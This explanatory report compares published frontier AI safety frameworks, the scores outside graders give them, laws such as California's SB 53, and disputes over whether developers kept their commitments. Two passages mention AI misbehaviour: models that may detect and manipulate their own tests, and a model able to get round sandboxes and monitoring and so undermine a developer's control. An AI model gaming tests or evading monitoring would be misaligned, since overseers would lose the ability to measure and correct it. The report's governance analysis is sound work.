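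A fairness count can reverse the companies' ranking on managing catastrophic risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve documents on that measure and placed Anthropic first and Cohere last.

But developers choose what their frameworks cover, and a reviewer may fairly criticise that choice. NVIDIA's framework addresses both discrimination and biological weapons, and some of the critics Pistillo surveys wanted frameworks to cover more kinds of risk, including present-day ones. The argument against a broader framework is that it is harder to enforce and easier to pad. Anthropic similarly says it wants to keep its policy focused on the catastrophic risks it considers most important.

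To find out how these developers address bias, the reviewer has to read other documents. One is the system card, a report published with a new model that describes its tests and safeguards. OpenAI's card for o1 (2024) and Anthropic's for Claude Opus 4 (2025) both give results on the Bias Benchmark for QA, a set of questions that tests whether a model relies on stereotypes. Another is the usage policy, which limits what customers may do with a model. In its report on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) assigns usage policies to its platform safety teams, separately from the preparedness team, which handles catastrophic risks. Even these documents can't show whether a particular lender's system treats applicants fairly, because that also depends on the lender's data and instructions.

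ASIC's other question was whether firms told consumers about AI. All three frameworks say plenty about disclosure, but to different people.

| | The public | Governments | People inside the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A Risk Report every three to six months, with some redactions; each new version of the policy by the day it takes effect | Policy recommendations on advanced biological and chemical threats; separate documents cover legal duties | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, receive each report and decision; at least 200 employees receive it unredacted |
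| OpenAI | Details of risk assessments when a model launches; material changes to the framework within 30 days | Incidents that the law requires it to report | Board-level bodies receive material changes to the framework |
| Google DeepMind | No fixed duty in its section on disclosures | It "aims" to share information about an unmitigated, material risk to public safety | Corporate governance bodies review updates |

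The table has no column for customers, because none of these provisions requires the company to tell a person that AI affected a decision about her. Suppose a lender uses Claude, Anthropic's model, to summarise loan applications. Anthropic could publish every Risk Report on time, and an applicant still wouldn't know that a model had summarised her application unless the lender told her.

Consumer disclosure should tell a refused applicant about one decision, soon enough to challenge it. Public reporting gives researchers, journalists and governments the information to judge a developer's risks on everyone's behalf. Requiring Anthropic to warn each loan applicant about biological weapons would make no sense. A keyword search for "transparency" can easily confuse the two kinds of disclosure. ASIC used the word for consumer disclosure, whereas California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act mainly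 requires developers to report to the public and the state.

### Where ASIC's method stops working

Unlike ASIC, a reviewer of frontier frameworks can read every published document, so her counts have no sampling error.

METR has already counted how many of the twelve frameworks contain each of nine elements. All twelve had safeguards for deployment, some form of accountability and a plan for updates. Nine had capability thresholds, eight had conditions for halting development, and seven addressed drawing out a model's full abilities during tests. With so few companies, each one changes the result by about eight percentage points. The count was also soon out of date, because METR used version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic completely rewrote two months later.

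A review of every published framework still leaves out the companies that published none. If all 12 frameworks include an accountability plan, the reviewer should report both 12 of 12 frameworks and 12 of 20 signatories, and name the important developers that never signed.

The criteria are a more serious problem, because the company under review writes them. Insurers answering the NAIC's questions also decide which of their models are high-risk, but an examiner can compare their practices with insurance law. Google DeepMind can accept its security for a dangerous model if it judges that security adequate, for instance because it matches what others apply to models with similar capabilities. That test is easy to pass if competitors protect their models badly. Anthropic must obtain an outside review of a heavily redacted Risk Report if the report covers a "highly capable" model, but Anthropic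 decides which models are highly capable.

The British government has recommended a better standard, under which developers define thresholds by "specific, testable observations" so that several people with the same information would agree on whether a model had crossed one. A reviewer can apply that standard without accepting a company's idea of what is acceptable.

Lenders refuse applicants every day, so an auditor has outcomes to test. The catastrophes that frontier frameworks are meant to prevent have not happened, so an auditor can't compare how often they occur at companies with good and bad documents. Stelling and colleagues point out that nuclear power and aviation improved their safety practices partly by learning from accidents, which may not be possible for frontier AI if the first serious accident is irreversible. Smaller incidents can still provide evidence, and Google DeepMind's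 framework lists the history of related events among the things to consider in an assessment. But a year without incidents is weak evidence that a framework works, because it's possible that nobody tried to defeat the safeguards.

The remaining problem is that Anthropic's threshold for automated research is harder to measure than a refusal rate, which anyone with the lender's files can calculate. A model can cross the threshold by being able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or through a dramatic acceleration in AI progress, which requires the rate of progress to double.

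Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power and make their methods three times as efficient. The combined gain is 3 × 3 = 9. Progress at double the rate fits two such years into one, so the gain would be 9 × 9 = 81. An auditor who doubled the nine and looked for a gain of 18 would declare the threshold crossed far too early. An auditor would also have to compare the pace with both the rate Anthropic would otherwise expect and the fastest sustained rate in the past without much help from AI, then judge whether automation was a plausible cause. Most of the data for this are inside the company, and part of the answer depends on estimating what would have happened without AI's help.

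Tests of dangerous abilities are less abstract but still uncertain. OpenAI treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because better tools and prompts may bring out more. It has also treated some models as having crossed a threshold without direct evidence, because it could not rule out that they had. A reviewer who finds "threshold reached" in a report therefore has to ask whether the company demonstrated the ability or was being cautious. Anthropic says that models may increasingly be able to detect tests and manipulate them.

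### What a reader can still check

Several of ASIC's checks work well on frameworks, especially those that only require a close reading.

The simplest check is whether a required item is present. Under the European Union's code for the most capable models, a company that signs must define measurable tiers for each systemic risk it identifies. OpenAI describes three tiers each for cyber attacks, CBRN and loss of control. For harmful manipulation, it describes no tiers and calls its approach exploratory. The published document is a summary of a fuller one, so the gap does not prove that OpenAI has broken the code, but a regulator could ask whether the fuller document defines the missing tiers.

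Assessing how clear a commitment is takes more judgement, but no laboratory work. An auditor can easily check Anthropic's commitment to publish a Risk Report every three to six months by looking at the publication dates. Google DeepMind's statement that it "may also consider" giving information to other organisations would be true even if it never gave them any. Such discretionary language can be reasonable where the science is unsettled, but an auditor can't hold the company to it.

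An auditor can also easily check whether a framework says who is responsible for it. Anthropic lists six duties for its Responsible Scaling Officer, including handling reports of possible non-compliance, and sends complaints about that officer to at least one board member. OpenAI identifies the legal entities responsible in the United States and Europe and the board-level bodies that oversee changes. Google DeepMind states that responsibilities are "clearly defined and allocated across all levels of the organization", but its governance section does not name anyone who holds them. An auditor would therefore know whom to interview first at Anthropic, but would have to ask Google DeepMind who the "appropriate governance function" is, which the company may well be able to answer.

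Comparing versions of a policy is probably the most useful check, though it was of little use in ASIC's review because the review looked at each firm only once. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them from 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) summarised the original policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would keep the risk acceptable. The current version commits the company to delaying development as needed if it has a significant lead over its competitors, or if there is strong evidence that all relevant competitors have strong safety measures that it has yet to match. In other cases, the company would "strongly consider" a pause.

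Anthropic argues that if one careful company stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the world could become less safe. This argument is serious and may be right. Outsiders could have tried to check the earlier commitment against Anthropic's own models and safeguards, but the new one also depends on what its competitors have and how Anthropic judges them. A reviewer who recorded only that both versions contain "conditions for halting development" would miss this change.

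The company's own list of changes is a good starting point, though not always enough. For July 2026, Anthropic listed five changes, including that the fully unredacted Risk Report would go to at least 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance. For the far larger rewrite in February, the list has only one sentence and a link to a separate explanation, so the reviewer needs to compare the old and new texts.

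She must also check that she is comparing the right documents. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that OpenAI no longer treated mass manipulation as a critical risk. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A year later, OpenAI listed harmful manipulation in its Frontier Governance Framework. OpenAI (2026) describes the newer document as an addition for legal purposes and the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach, so the listing does not show that OpenAI reversed its decision. OpenAI probably listed manipulation because it is one of the four risks that the European code requires signatories to assess.

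### Are the frameworks voluntary?

Anthropic (2026) called its policy a "voluntary framework" when it announced the February rewrite. The term fairly describes the policy's origins and the Seoul commitments, which have no penalty for companies that break them, but it no longer fits frontier frameworks in general.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, has been in force since 1 January 2026. A large frontier developer, broadly one with annual revenue above $500 million, must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. It must describe how the company sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, applies safeguards, uses outside assessors, protects its models from theft, responds to incidents and governs all of this internally. It must also cover risks from models the company uses only internally. The developer must review the framework every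 year and publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days.

The act requires a transparency report with each new frontier model. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The act also prohibits materially false statements about following the framework. It doesn't require developers to disclose anything about fairness.

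New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, follows California's approach. Large developers will have to publish and follow a framework, and report safety incidents within 72 hours. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. Providers can show that they are meeting these duties by signing the voluntary Code of Practice or by other means. A company that signs must give the EU's AI Office its framework and reports on its models, but it only has to publish summaries where these are needed to assess or reduce systemic risks. The AI Office may therefore have a much fuller document than the public does.

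SB 53 requires a company to write its own rules and comply with them, but does not specify how dangerous a model may be or what the safeguards must achieve. Stelling and colleagues note that each violation can cost up to $1 million, but that it remains legally unclear what counts as one. If OpenAI made a material change to its framework and published nothing for two months, the violation would be clear. If it released a model after a "holistic judgment" that the risk was acceptable, a court would have much less basis for finding a violation. A company that makes no specific commitments has little to violate, so its lawyers have the same reason as a lender's to keep the wording vague.

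Companies can also keep their more ambitious promises outside the framework that the law requires. OpenAI uses its Frontier Governance Framework to meet SB 53's requirement, and keeps the Preparedness Framework for practices that may go beyond the law. Anthropic likewise handles the act's requirements in separate compliance documents, though it says its Responsible Scaling Policy may serve some regulatory purposes. A reviewer who finds that either company broke a promise in its better-known policy therefore has to check whether the promise also appears in the company's SB 53 framework. If it doesn't, the fine for violating that framework may not apply.

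## What do outside graders find in the frameworks?

California can fine a large developer for breaking rules it wrote itself, so it matters how strict those rules are. Stelling and colleagues tried to measure this for SaferAI, an organisation that rates how AI companies manage risk. They scored the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria. Scores ranged from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%.

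These are scores for documents. Anthropic's policy contained roughly a third of what SaferAI thinks a framework should contain, weighted by importance.

### How SaferAI scores a framework

SaferAI adapted its criteria from risk management in fields such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. The criteria fall into four groups, each counting for a quarter of the total score. Risk identification covers whether the company lists known dangers, looks for unknown ones and works out how each could lead to harm. Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk the company will accept and how it will measure whether a model is approaching that limit. Risk treatment covers security, safeguards against misuse, and evidence that a model will not cause harm without anyone directing it to. Risk governance covers who makes decisions about risk, who can object to them and who provides oversight.

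A framework scores 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100% on each criterion. It scores 0% if it doesn't mention the criterion, 10% if it only acknowledges it, and 25% if it addresses it partially with few details. The steps are smaller at both ends of the scale, partly because the researchers wanted to separate frameworks that don't mention a criterion from those that mention it in passing. ASIC's count of fairness policies, by contrast, gave a passing mention the same credit as a binding rule.

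One researcher first scored three of the groups, and a second scored governance. Two others then reviewed every score for consistency between companies. The team published its reasoning for all 780 combinations of company and criterion, with suggested improvements and quotations from the frameworks. An outsider who disagrees with a score can therefore look up the passage behind it, which isn't possible with ASIC's totals.

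| | Identification | Analysis and evaluation | Treatment | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| Median of all twelve | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
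| Best provisions combined | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% | 54% |

The four groups count equally, so Anthropic's overall score is the average of its group scores, (26 + 21 + 41 + 49) / 4 = 34.25, which rounds to 34%. Among the companies missing from the table, Microsoft and Amazon scored 18%, xAI and NVIDIA 16%, Magic 11% and Naver 10%.

The bottom row describes an imaginary company that copied the highest-scoring provision for each criterion from among the twelve companies' provisions. That company would score 54%, three times the median.

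### What the companies promise

Companies did best where they could borrow from established practice. Amazon scored 74% for protecting its models from theft, with nearly three pages on encryption and other security measures. Ten of the twelve companies scored at least 50% for explaining how they decide whether a model may go ahead. Anthropic scored 100% for stating how often it would test its models, because it committed to testing both at set time intervals and when the computing power used for training increased by set amounts.

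The frameworks scored lowest on looking for unknown risks before release. Nine of the twelve scored 0, and the other three scored no more than 10%. The median score was 6% for showing that a model would not cause harm by itself, where companies mostly described research they hoped to do. No company promised that outside evaluators could write up their findings without interference.

No company stated how much risk it would accept as a combination of probability and severity. SaferAI's glossary gives the example of less than a 1% chance per year of more than $500 million in economic damage. In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI counts harm as severe if thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or if the economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. But it does not say what chance of such harm would be too high, so a reader can't tell whether OpenAI would release a model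 with a one-in-a-hundred risk or only one with a one-in-a-million risk.

The gap between the typical company's score and the score for the best provisions combined is largest in governance, where the typical company scores 20% and the combination scores 75%. Only Anthropic described in any detail a senior officer responsible for these risks. Seven companies scored 0 for involving their internal auditors, although internal audit is a routine function in large companies.

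### "May" and "will"

SaferAI scores commitments worded "we may consider" lower than those worded "we will". It argues that a framework should let outsiders examine a company's plans before a danger appears, which they can't do if the company has left those plans open.

The criterion on outside audits shows how much wording can affect a score. G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, commits to "annual external audits" of whether it complies with its framework, and scored 90%. Google DeepMind and xAI only raise the possibility of involving outside experts, and each scored 10%. This criterion makes up half the mark for audits, which make up a fifth of governance, which makes up a quarter of the total, so it carries 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.25 = 2.5% of the weight. The 80-point difference therefore changes the overall score by two points, about a tenth of Google DeepMind's overall score. Part of the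 difference is due to detail rather than firmness, since G42 also says how often the audits will happen and what they will check.

Two companies revised their frameworks during the study, and scores fell as the wording changed. In February 2025, xAI committed to having outside experts test its safeguards by attacking them. By August it said only that it "may" give such experts unredacted versions of its publications. Google DeepMind's version 2.0 said that its safety case, the structured argument that a model is safe enough, "will be updated". In version 3.0 the safety case "may be updated if deemed necessary". Version 2.0 also named three internal councils involved in governance. Version 3.0 replaced them with an unnamed "appropriate governance function", so an auditor now has to ask what that is.

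According to Stelling and colleagues, these revisions came without a clear justification, whereas Anthropic published a long explanation of its February 2026 rewrite. When a company replaces a firm promise with a vague one, readers can't tell whether it learned that the promise was unworkable or wanted more freedom.

SaferAI partly allows for cautious drafting. On some criteria, it gives credit for outside audits in place of firm public promises, because an auditor can verify what the company does.

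### What the scores leave out

The researchers took each framework at face value and ignored system cards, research papers and internal practice. A careful company will therefore score badly if its document is thin. The researchers defend this result by arguing that companies ought to publish their commitments, even though detailed ones may expose them to legal liability. They accept that their method can't detect when a careless company scores well because its document is detailed.

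They also scored whether a framework described a process, without judging whether the process was good. A company could earn a high score for defining a capability threshold even if it set the threshold so high that a dangerous model would never reach it before release. It could also earn a high score for promising an outside audit, even if it then chose an auditor with too little expertise. SaferAI's scores therefore measure in great detail what a framework covers, but are a weaker measure of how well its processes are designed.

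Scoring takes judgement, even with a checklist for every criterion. The researchers acknowledge that the line between "partially addressed" (25%) and "moderately addressed" (50%) isn't always sharp, and that reasonable people might disagree about an ambiguous passage.

SaferAI also helped to write G42's framework, which came third, ahead of those of Meta, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The study discloses this involvement in footnotes. The connection matters even if the scoring was unbiased, because a company advised by the people who wrote the marking scheme is likely to produce a document that fits it. Without G42, the 54% for the best provisions combined would fall to about 52% on the published weights.

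Anthropic's score is out of date because the company has since replaced the policy that the researchers assessed, version 2.2 from May 2025. That version scored 50% on the criterion for halting development when safeguards fall short, which carries 3.25% of the total weight. If the newer, more conditional commitment scored 10%, Anthropic would lose 1.3 points, more than its one-point lead over OpenAI. But the newer policy also introduced regular Risk Reports, which might raise other scores, so finding the new total would require rescoring the whole document. Google DeepMind has also revised its framework since SaferAI scored it.

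### A rubric without a total

Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposed a different approach in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*. Their rubric has seven criteria, broken down into 21 more specific indicators. They wrote it when only four companies had published frameworks.

| Category | Criterion | What the grader judges |
|---|---|---|
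| Effectiveness | Credibility | Whether following the framework would keep risks acceptable |
| | Robustness | Whether it allows for uncertainty and for safeguards that fail |
| Adherence | Feasibility | How hard the commitments are to meet |
| | Compliance | How likely the company is to keep them |
| | Empowerment | Whether the responsible staff have enough resources and independence |
| Assurance | Transparency | Whether outsiders can understand the commitments and the reasons for them |
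| | External scrutiny | Whether third parties examine the framework and its use |

Each criterion gets a grade from A to F. An A means any further improvement would be marginal, and an F means almost every part needs work. The grades measure quality, so a threshold too high to catch a dangerous model would lose marks for credibility, even if the company had defined it precisely.

Graders have difficulty finding out enough to grade the frameworks. Alaga and colleagues suggest three methods. In a survey, independent experts grade each framework separately, ideally with more than 20 taking part. In a Delphi study, the experts also see each other's anonymous reasons, discuss them and may then change their grades. In an audit, the graders see confidential material and interview staff. Alaga and colleagues consider audits particularly useful for grading credibility, feasibility, compliance and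 empowerment, four of the seven criteria. Someone with only the published text can grade transparency fairly well but will mostly be guessing about empowerment.

The paper gives a sample table of grades for five invented frameworks and does not grade any real ones. Stelling and colleagues expect that a framework that scores well on their 65 criteria would also do well on a rubric like the paper's. That is plausible, but somewhat at odds with their own warning that they did not assess quality.

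Alaga and colleagues advise against a single overall grade because a framework with an F for credibility and robustness would not deserve praise, even if it had an A for everything else. An average hides this kind of failure. Under SaferAI's method, a company that scored 100% in three groups and 0% in the fourth would get 75% overall.

For graders who want a total anyway, the paper tentatively suggests multiplying the three categories together, each with its own weight:

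total = (*w*₁ × effectiveness) × (*w*₂ × adherence) × (*w*₃ × assurance)

A zero in any category then makes the total zero. But the weights in this formula don't affect the ranking, because they multiply every company's result by the same number, *w*₁*w*₂*w*₃. To make effectiveness count for more, a grader would have to raise it to a power, for example by squaring it.

Whether SaferAI's four scores are averaged or multiplied could change which company ranks first. Multiplying them and taking the fourth root, which converts the result back to a percentage, gives OpenAI 33.0% and Anthropic 32.4%. OpenAI moves ahead because its scores are more even.

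### Seven reviewers and a letter grade

A newer set of grades, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas, only one of which is safety frameworks. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence up to 3 June from public sources and a survey of the companies. Seven outside experts then graded each area, weighting the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute averaged their grades.

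| | SaferAI | Index: safety frameworks | Index: overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C (2.28) |
| Meta | 21% | C- | D+ (1.32) |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | C (2.01) |
| xAI | 16% | D | F (0.65) |

The letter grades are less precise than they look. OpenAI got a C because it scored 0.02 below 2.3, where a C+ starts. Google DeepMind also got a C, though it scored 0.27 lower than OpenAI. If one of the seven reviewers had graded OpenAI a full letter higher throughout, its average would have risen by about 0.14, enough for a C+.

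The index also grades companies that have published no framework. Z.ai, the Chinese developer also known as Zhipu AI, got a D- for safety frameworks, although the Future of Life Institute says the company has published none and the grade largely reflects Chinese regulation. SaferAI left such companies out. Neither choice is wrong, but readers comparing xAI's D with Z.ai's D- should know that only xAI's grade is based on the company's own framework.

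The reviewers' complaints about the frameworks resemble SaferAI's. They found that the documents sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clear decision-making authority. They were tougher than SaferAI on OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which advises management. SaferAI gave OpenAI 90% for having the group and a separate 50% for the group's ability to challenge management, since OpenAI's leaders can act without the group. The index recommends removing the leaders' power to override it.

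The reviewers also criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping pledges to pause unilaterally if their models came close to certain limits. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interprets this as a sign that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have built a lasting replacement. The overall grades barely reflect the change. Anthropic had a C+ in the previous edition, in December 2025, and still has one after rewriting its policy, a change the institute wants it to reverse.

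### Why Meta and Google DeepMind change places

Meta is just ahead of Google DeepMind in SaferAI's scoring but well behind it in the index. The gap is even wider in AI Lab Watch, a scorecard by Zach Stein-Perlman, which gives Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, according to Stelling and colleagues.

They attribute this to SaferAI scoring only what a framework commits the company to do, while the other two also count work such as safety research and reports on individual models. Meta's framework does well with SaferAI because it describes the catastrophes Meta wants to prevent and how a model might cause them. In one scenario, a model breaks into a well-defended company network and carries out the whole attack without human help. Meta scored 41% for this kind of risk modelling, against 13% for Google DeepMind. It also did better on watching for new risks after release. Google DeepMind covered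 more kinds of risk and described its safeguards better, but lost marks for discretionary wording.

This explains much of the difference, but not all of it. When the index's reviewers graded safety frameworks on their own, Google DeepMind still scored higher, with a C to Meta's C-. The reviewers may have been looking at a later version, and they were free to value different things. The Future of Life Institute counts it as progress that Google DeepMind's updated framework addresses manipulation, misalignment and models used inside the company. Graders will tend to prefer Google DeepMind's document if they care most about the range of risks, and Meta's if they care most about firm commitments.

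SaferAI's ranking of Meta and Google DeepMind depends on how its four published scores are weighted. A simple average gives Meta 21.25 and Google DeepMind 20.5. If risk treatment counted for 40% and the other three groups for 20% each, Google DeepMind would lead by 21.8 to 21.0. That weighting is easy to defend, since safeguards are what stop a dangerous model from doing harm. The gap between either company and Cohere would remain under almost any reasonable weighting.

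### Would two graders give the same marks?

Two graders can reasonably disagree about which criteria matter. It is more worrying if they apply the same criterion to the same text and reach different answers, because the score then depends on the grader. To test for this, two people can grade the same framework separately and count how often they agree.

Suppose they answer yes or no on 20 criteria.

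| | Second grader: yes | Second grader: no |
|---|---|---|
| First grader: yes | 8 | 3 |
| First grader: no | 3 | 6 |

The two graders agree on 14 of the 20 criteria, or 70%, but they would agree on some by chance. Each grader said yes to 11 criteria (55%) and no to nine (45%). If their answers were unrelated, they would both say yes 0.55 × 0.55 = 30.25% of the time and both say no 0.45 × 0.45 = 20.25% of the time, so they would agree 50.5% of the time.

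Cohen's kappa, a statistic named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for this. If *p*ₒ is the agreement observed and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance, then

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ) = (0.70 − 0.505) / (1 − 0.505) ≈ 0.39

A kappa of 0 means the graders agreed no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means they always agreed. These two graders got about 39% of the way from chance to perfect agreement, which is much less impressive than 70%.

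The correction matters even more when most answers are the same, as they often are with frameworks. If both graders say no to 17 of 20 criteria, both say yes to one, and each alone says yes to one of the other two, they agree 90% of the time. But each says no to 18 of the 20, so chance alone would produce 82% agreement, and kappa is only about 0.44. On a scale like SaferAI's, a grader could use weighted kappa, which treats a disagreement between 25% and 50% as less serious than one between 0% and 90%.

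Neither SaferAI nor the Future of Life Institute gives such a figure in describing its method. Stelling and colleagues say they revised their scores until disagreements were minimal. This probably improved the scores, but it does not measure how closely two people working separately would have agreed, and each criterion had only one initial scorer. The institute has seven sets of grades that it could compare but keeps them confidential. Alaga and colleagues, who warn that their own criteria could produce inconsistent scores, suggest that graders report how much their grades varied.

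Some disagreement among graders comes from the frameworks themselves. OpenAI's original framework depended partly on whether a model gave "meaningfully improved assistance" to someone building a weapon, a phrase that careful readers could interpret differently. Pistillo proposes that standards bodies agree on a list of precursory capabilities, the smaller skills that a model must have before it can do something dangerous. Developers would test for these skills and define their thresholds in terms of them. Graders would then compare every framework with the same list instead of working with each company's own definitions.

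Because SaferAI publishes its reasoning, a proper test of agreement is possible. Another team could score 100 of the 780 combinations without looking at SaferAI's answers, then calculate a weighted kappa. A language model could be tested the same way, and it could apply all 65 criteria to a new framework on the day it appeared. The testers would have to make sure that the model had not been trained on SaferAI's scores. Checking that it gave the same answer twice would not be enough, since a grader can be consistently wrong. And if companies had access to the same model, they could keep adjusting their wording until the score rose.

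### Is the yardstick fair?

Aviation and nuclear power have had decades to develop their safety practices, while the first frontier safety framework dates from September 2023. Holding AI companies to the standards of those industries could make a reasonable first attempt look negligent. It could also push companies to publish figures more precise than their evidence supports. No one can reliably calculate the yearly probability that a new model will cause $500 million of damage, so a company that published such a figure to please a grader might mislead people more than one that admitted it didn't know.

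SaferAI agrees that its criteria are aspirational and that low scores may be natural in a young field. It chose this standard because regulators, investors and the public may expect the same assurance from AI companies as from other dangerous industries. Stelling and colleagues add that many of the criteria match practices that experts broadly supported in an earlier survey, and that some resemble provisions of the EU's code of practice.

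Their strongest reply is that a company could score 54% by adopting only provisions already in its peers' published frameworks. That would triple a typical company's score.

The figure probably overstates what one company could achieve. It uses the highest of twelve scores on each criterion, so it tends to include scores that were a little too generous. Some of the best provisions may also have been easy to write. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the top score belongs to a company outside the five that the researchers regard as leaders in AI capabilities. The researchers suggest that such companies may face less pressure to carry out what they promise.

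The reply is much stronger for governance than for risk analysis. A company can appoint a risk officer, set up a board committee or involve its internal auditors without a scientific breakthrough, and the best governance provisions combined score 75%. The best provisions for risk analysis and evaluation score only 39% combined, which suggests that nobody yet knows how to do much of what SaferAI asks for. It is therefore fairer to criticize Cohere for its 7% in governance than for its 5% in risk analysis.

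How harshly to judge the rest depends on what the frameworks are for. A company that uses its framework to work out its own approach to a new problem has good reason to keep the wording flexible, and Stelling and colleagues think current frameworks suit this purpose better than outside accountability. But California and the EU now use these documents to hold companies to account, and for that a regulator needs commitments specific enough to check, even in a young field.

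## Have developers done what their frameworks say?

SaferAI graded what developers had promised, but not whether they kept their promises. There is much less evidence on that. It consists of one study that scored 16 companies on an earlier set of commitments, and a handful of cases, most involving OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI.

### Sixteen companies and the White House

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple added its name in July 2024. The companies agreed, for example, to attack their own models in search of weaknesses, to protect model weights (the numbers a thief would need to run a copy of the model) and to report on their models' abilities and limits. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence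 that each company had met them, using only what that company had published by 31 December 2024.

Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363 (76%), and the whole team discussed the rest. If each scorer answered yes about as often as yes appears in the final scores, Cohen's kappa would be about 0.51, or roughly halfway from chance to perfect agreement, which is modest for yes-or-no questions.

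The average company scored 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with 13%.

Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. On the other seven, a company that did the work without disclosing it scored the same as one that did nothing, so the scores don't show that the average company broke 47% of its promises. This matters most for the protection of model weights, where 11 of the 16 companies scored zero, because a company may have good security reasons not to describe its defences. Wang and colleagues give the average for this commitment as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. Only the lower figure fits their other results. The commitment had three indicators, 11 companies met none of them and no company met all three, so the average could not have exceeded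 10 out of 48, or 21%.

Some scores are also too generous. The highest average, 92%, was for labelling AI-generated sound and images, but many of the companies with full marks had no models that produced either. The researchers also gave credit for a helpful step even if the company was doing something else that undermined it. Meta got its point on protecting children for partnering with two child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

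The study therefore measures how much evidence companies chose to publish. It can't identify broken promises, because a company that keeps a promise but publishes no evidence scores zero, the same as one that breaks it.

### Breach, amendment, silence and compliance

Individual cases give a clearer picture if the reviewer separates the different kinds. Suppose a developer promises to test every new model for hacking skills before releasing it.

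| | What the developer does | What a reader of its documents can see |
|---|---|---|
| Breach | Releases a model without the test | The rule, and the breach only if something the developer publishes gives it away |
| Amendment | Deletes the promise, then releases the model | The change, if both versions are public |
| Silence | Lets staff use the untested model inside the company, which the promise did not cover | The gap in the rule, but not what happens there |
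| Compliance | Delays the release to finish the test | The rule, and the developer's own account of the delay |

Real cases are less tidy, and companies and their critics often disagree about which row a case belongs in.

### Grok 4 without a system card

xAI released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without a system card, as Nolan reported in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports* (2025). At the time, xAI had only the draft framework it had published in February. It had also signed the Seoul commitments, under which companies promised to be open about how they carried out their safety measures, with exceptions for sensitive information. That promise is loose enough for xAI to argue that a missing card did not break it. The stronger complaint was that xAI had ignored what other leading developers treat as standard practice.

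Some of the criticism came from competitors. Futurism's *Ring The Alarm* quotes Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, who conceded that Google and OpenAI also had problems with safety evaluations. He argued that they at least tested their models before release and documented the findings, whereas xAI did not. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, replied that it was "false" to suggest that the company had run no tests for dangerous capabilities. xAI published a card about six weeks after the release.

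The card was visibly missing on the day of release, but outsiders could not tell whether xAI had skipped the tests or had run them without publishing the results. Hendrycks's denial did not settle which tests xAI had run. An anonymous researcher on the LessWrong forum tried the model and reported that it appeared to have "no meaningful safety guardrails". One person's informal test is weak evidence, but it concerns the model's behaviour, which could not be assessed by searching for documents.

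### GPT-5.3-Codex and one row of a table

The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model OpenAI released on 5 February 2026, involves a much more specific rule. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it the company's first model to reach "high" for cybersecurity under the Preparedness Framework (Fortune, 2026). *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without safeguards its own framework required, and had therefore broken SB 53, which had been in force for five weeks when the model was released.

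The version of the framework then in force dated from April 2025. In a table, OpenAI listed what it would do once a model reached High cyber capability. One item requires safeguards against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment", with no further condition. The column beside it explains the danger. There OpenAI wrote that, "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, a model able to get round sandboxes and monitoring could undermine the company's control over every other risk. (Long-range autonomy means carrying out a long series of actions, such as a cyber attack, without human direction. A sandbox is a closed computing environment for testing software.)

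OpenAI said the wording was "ambiguous" and that it needed the extra safeguards only for a model with both abilities. It had explained this reading in the safety report published with GPT-5.3-Codex, and it considered itself in full compliance because it believed the model lacked long-range autonomy. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the documents did not look ambiguous to him and that OpenAI should have admitted the lapse or updated the framework first.

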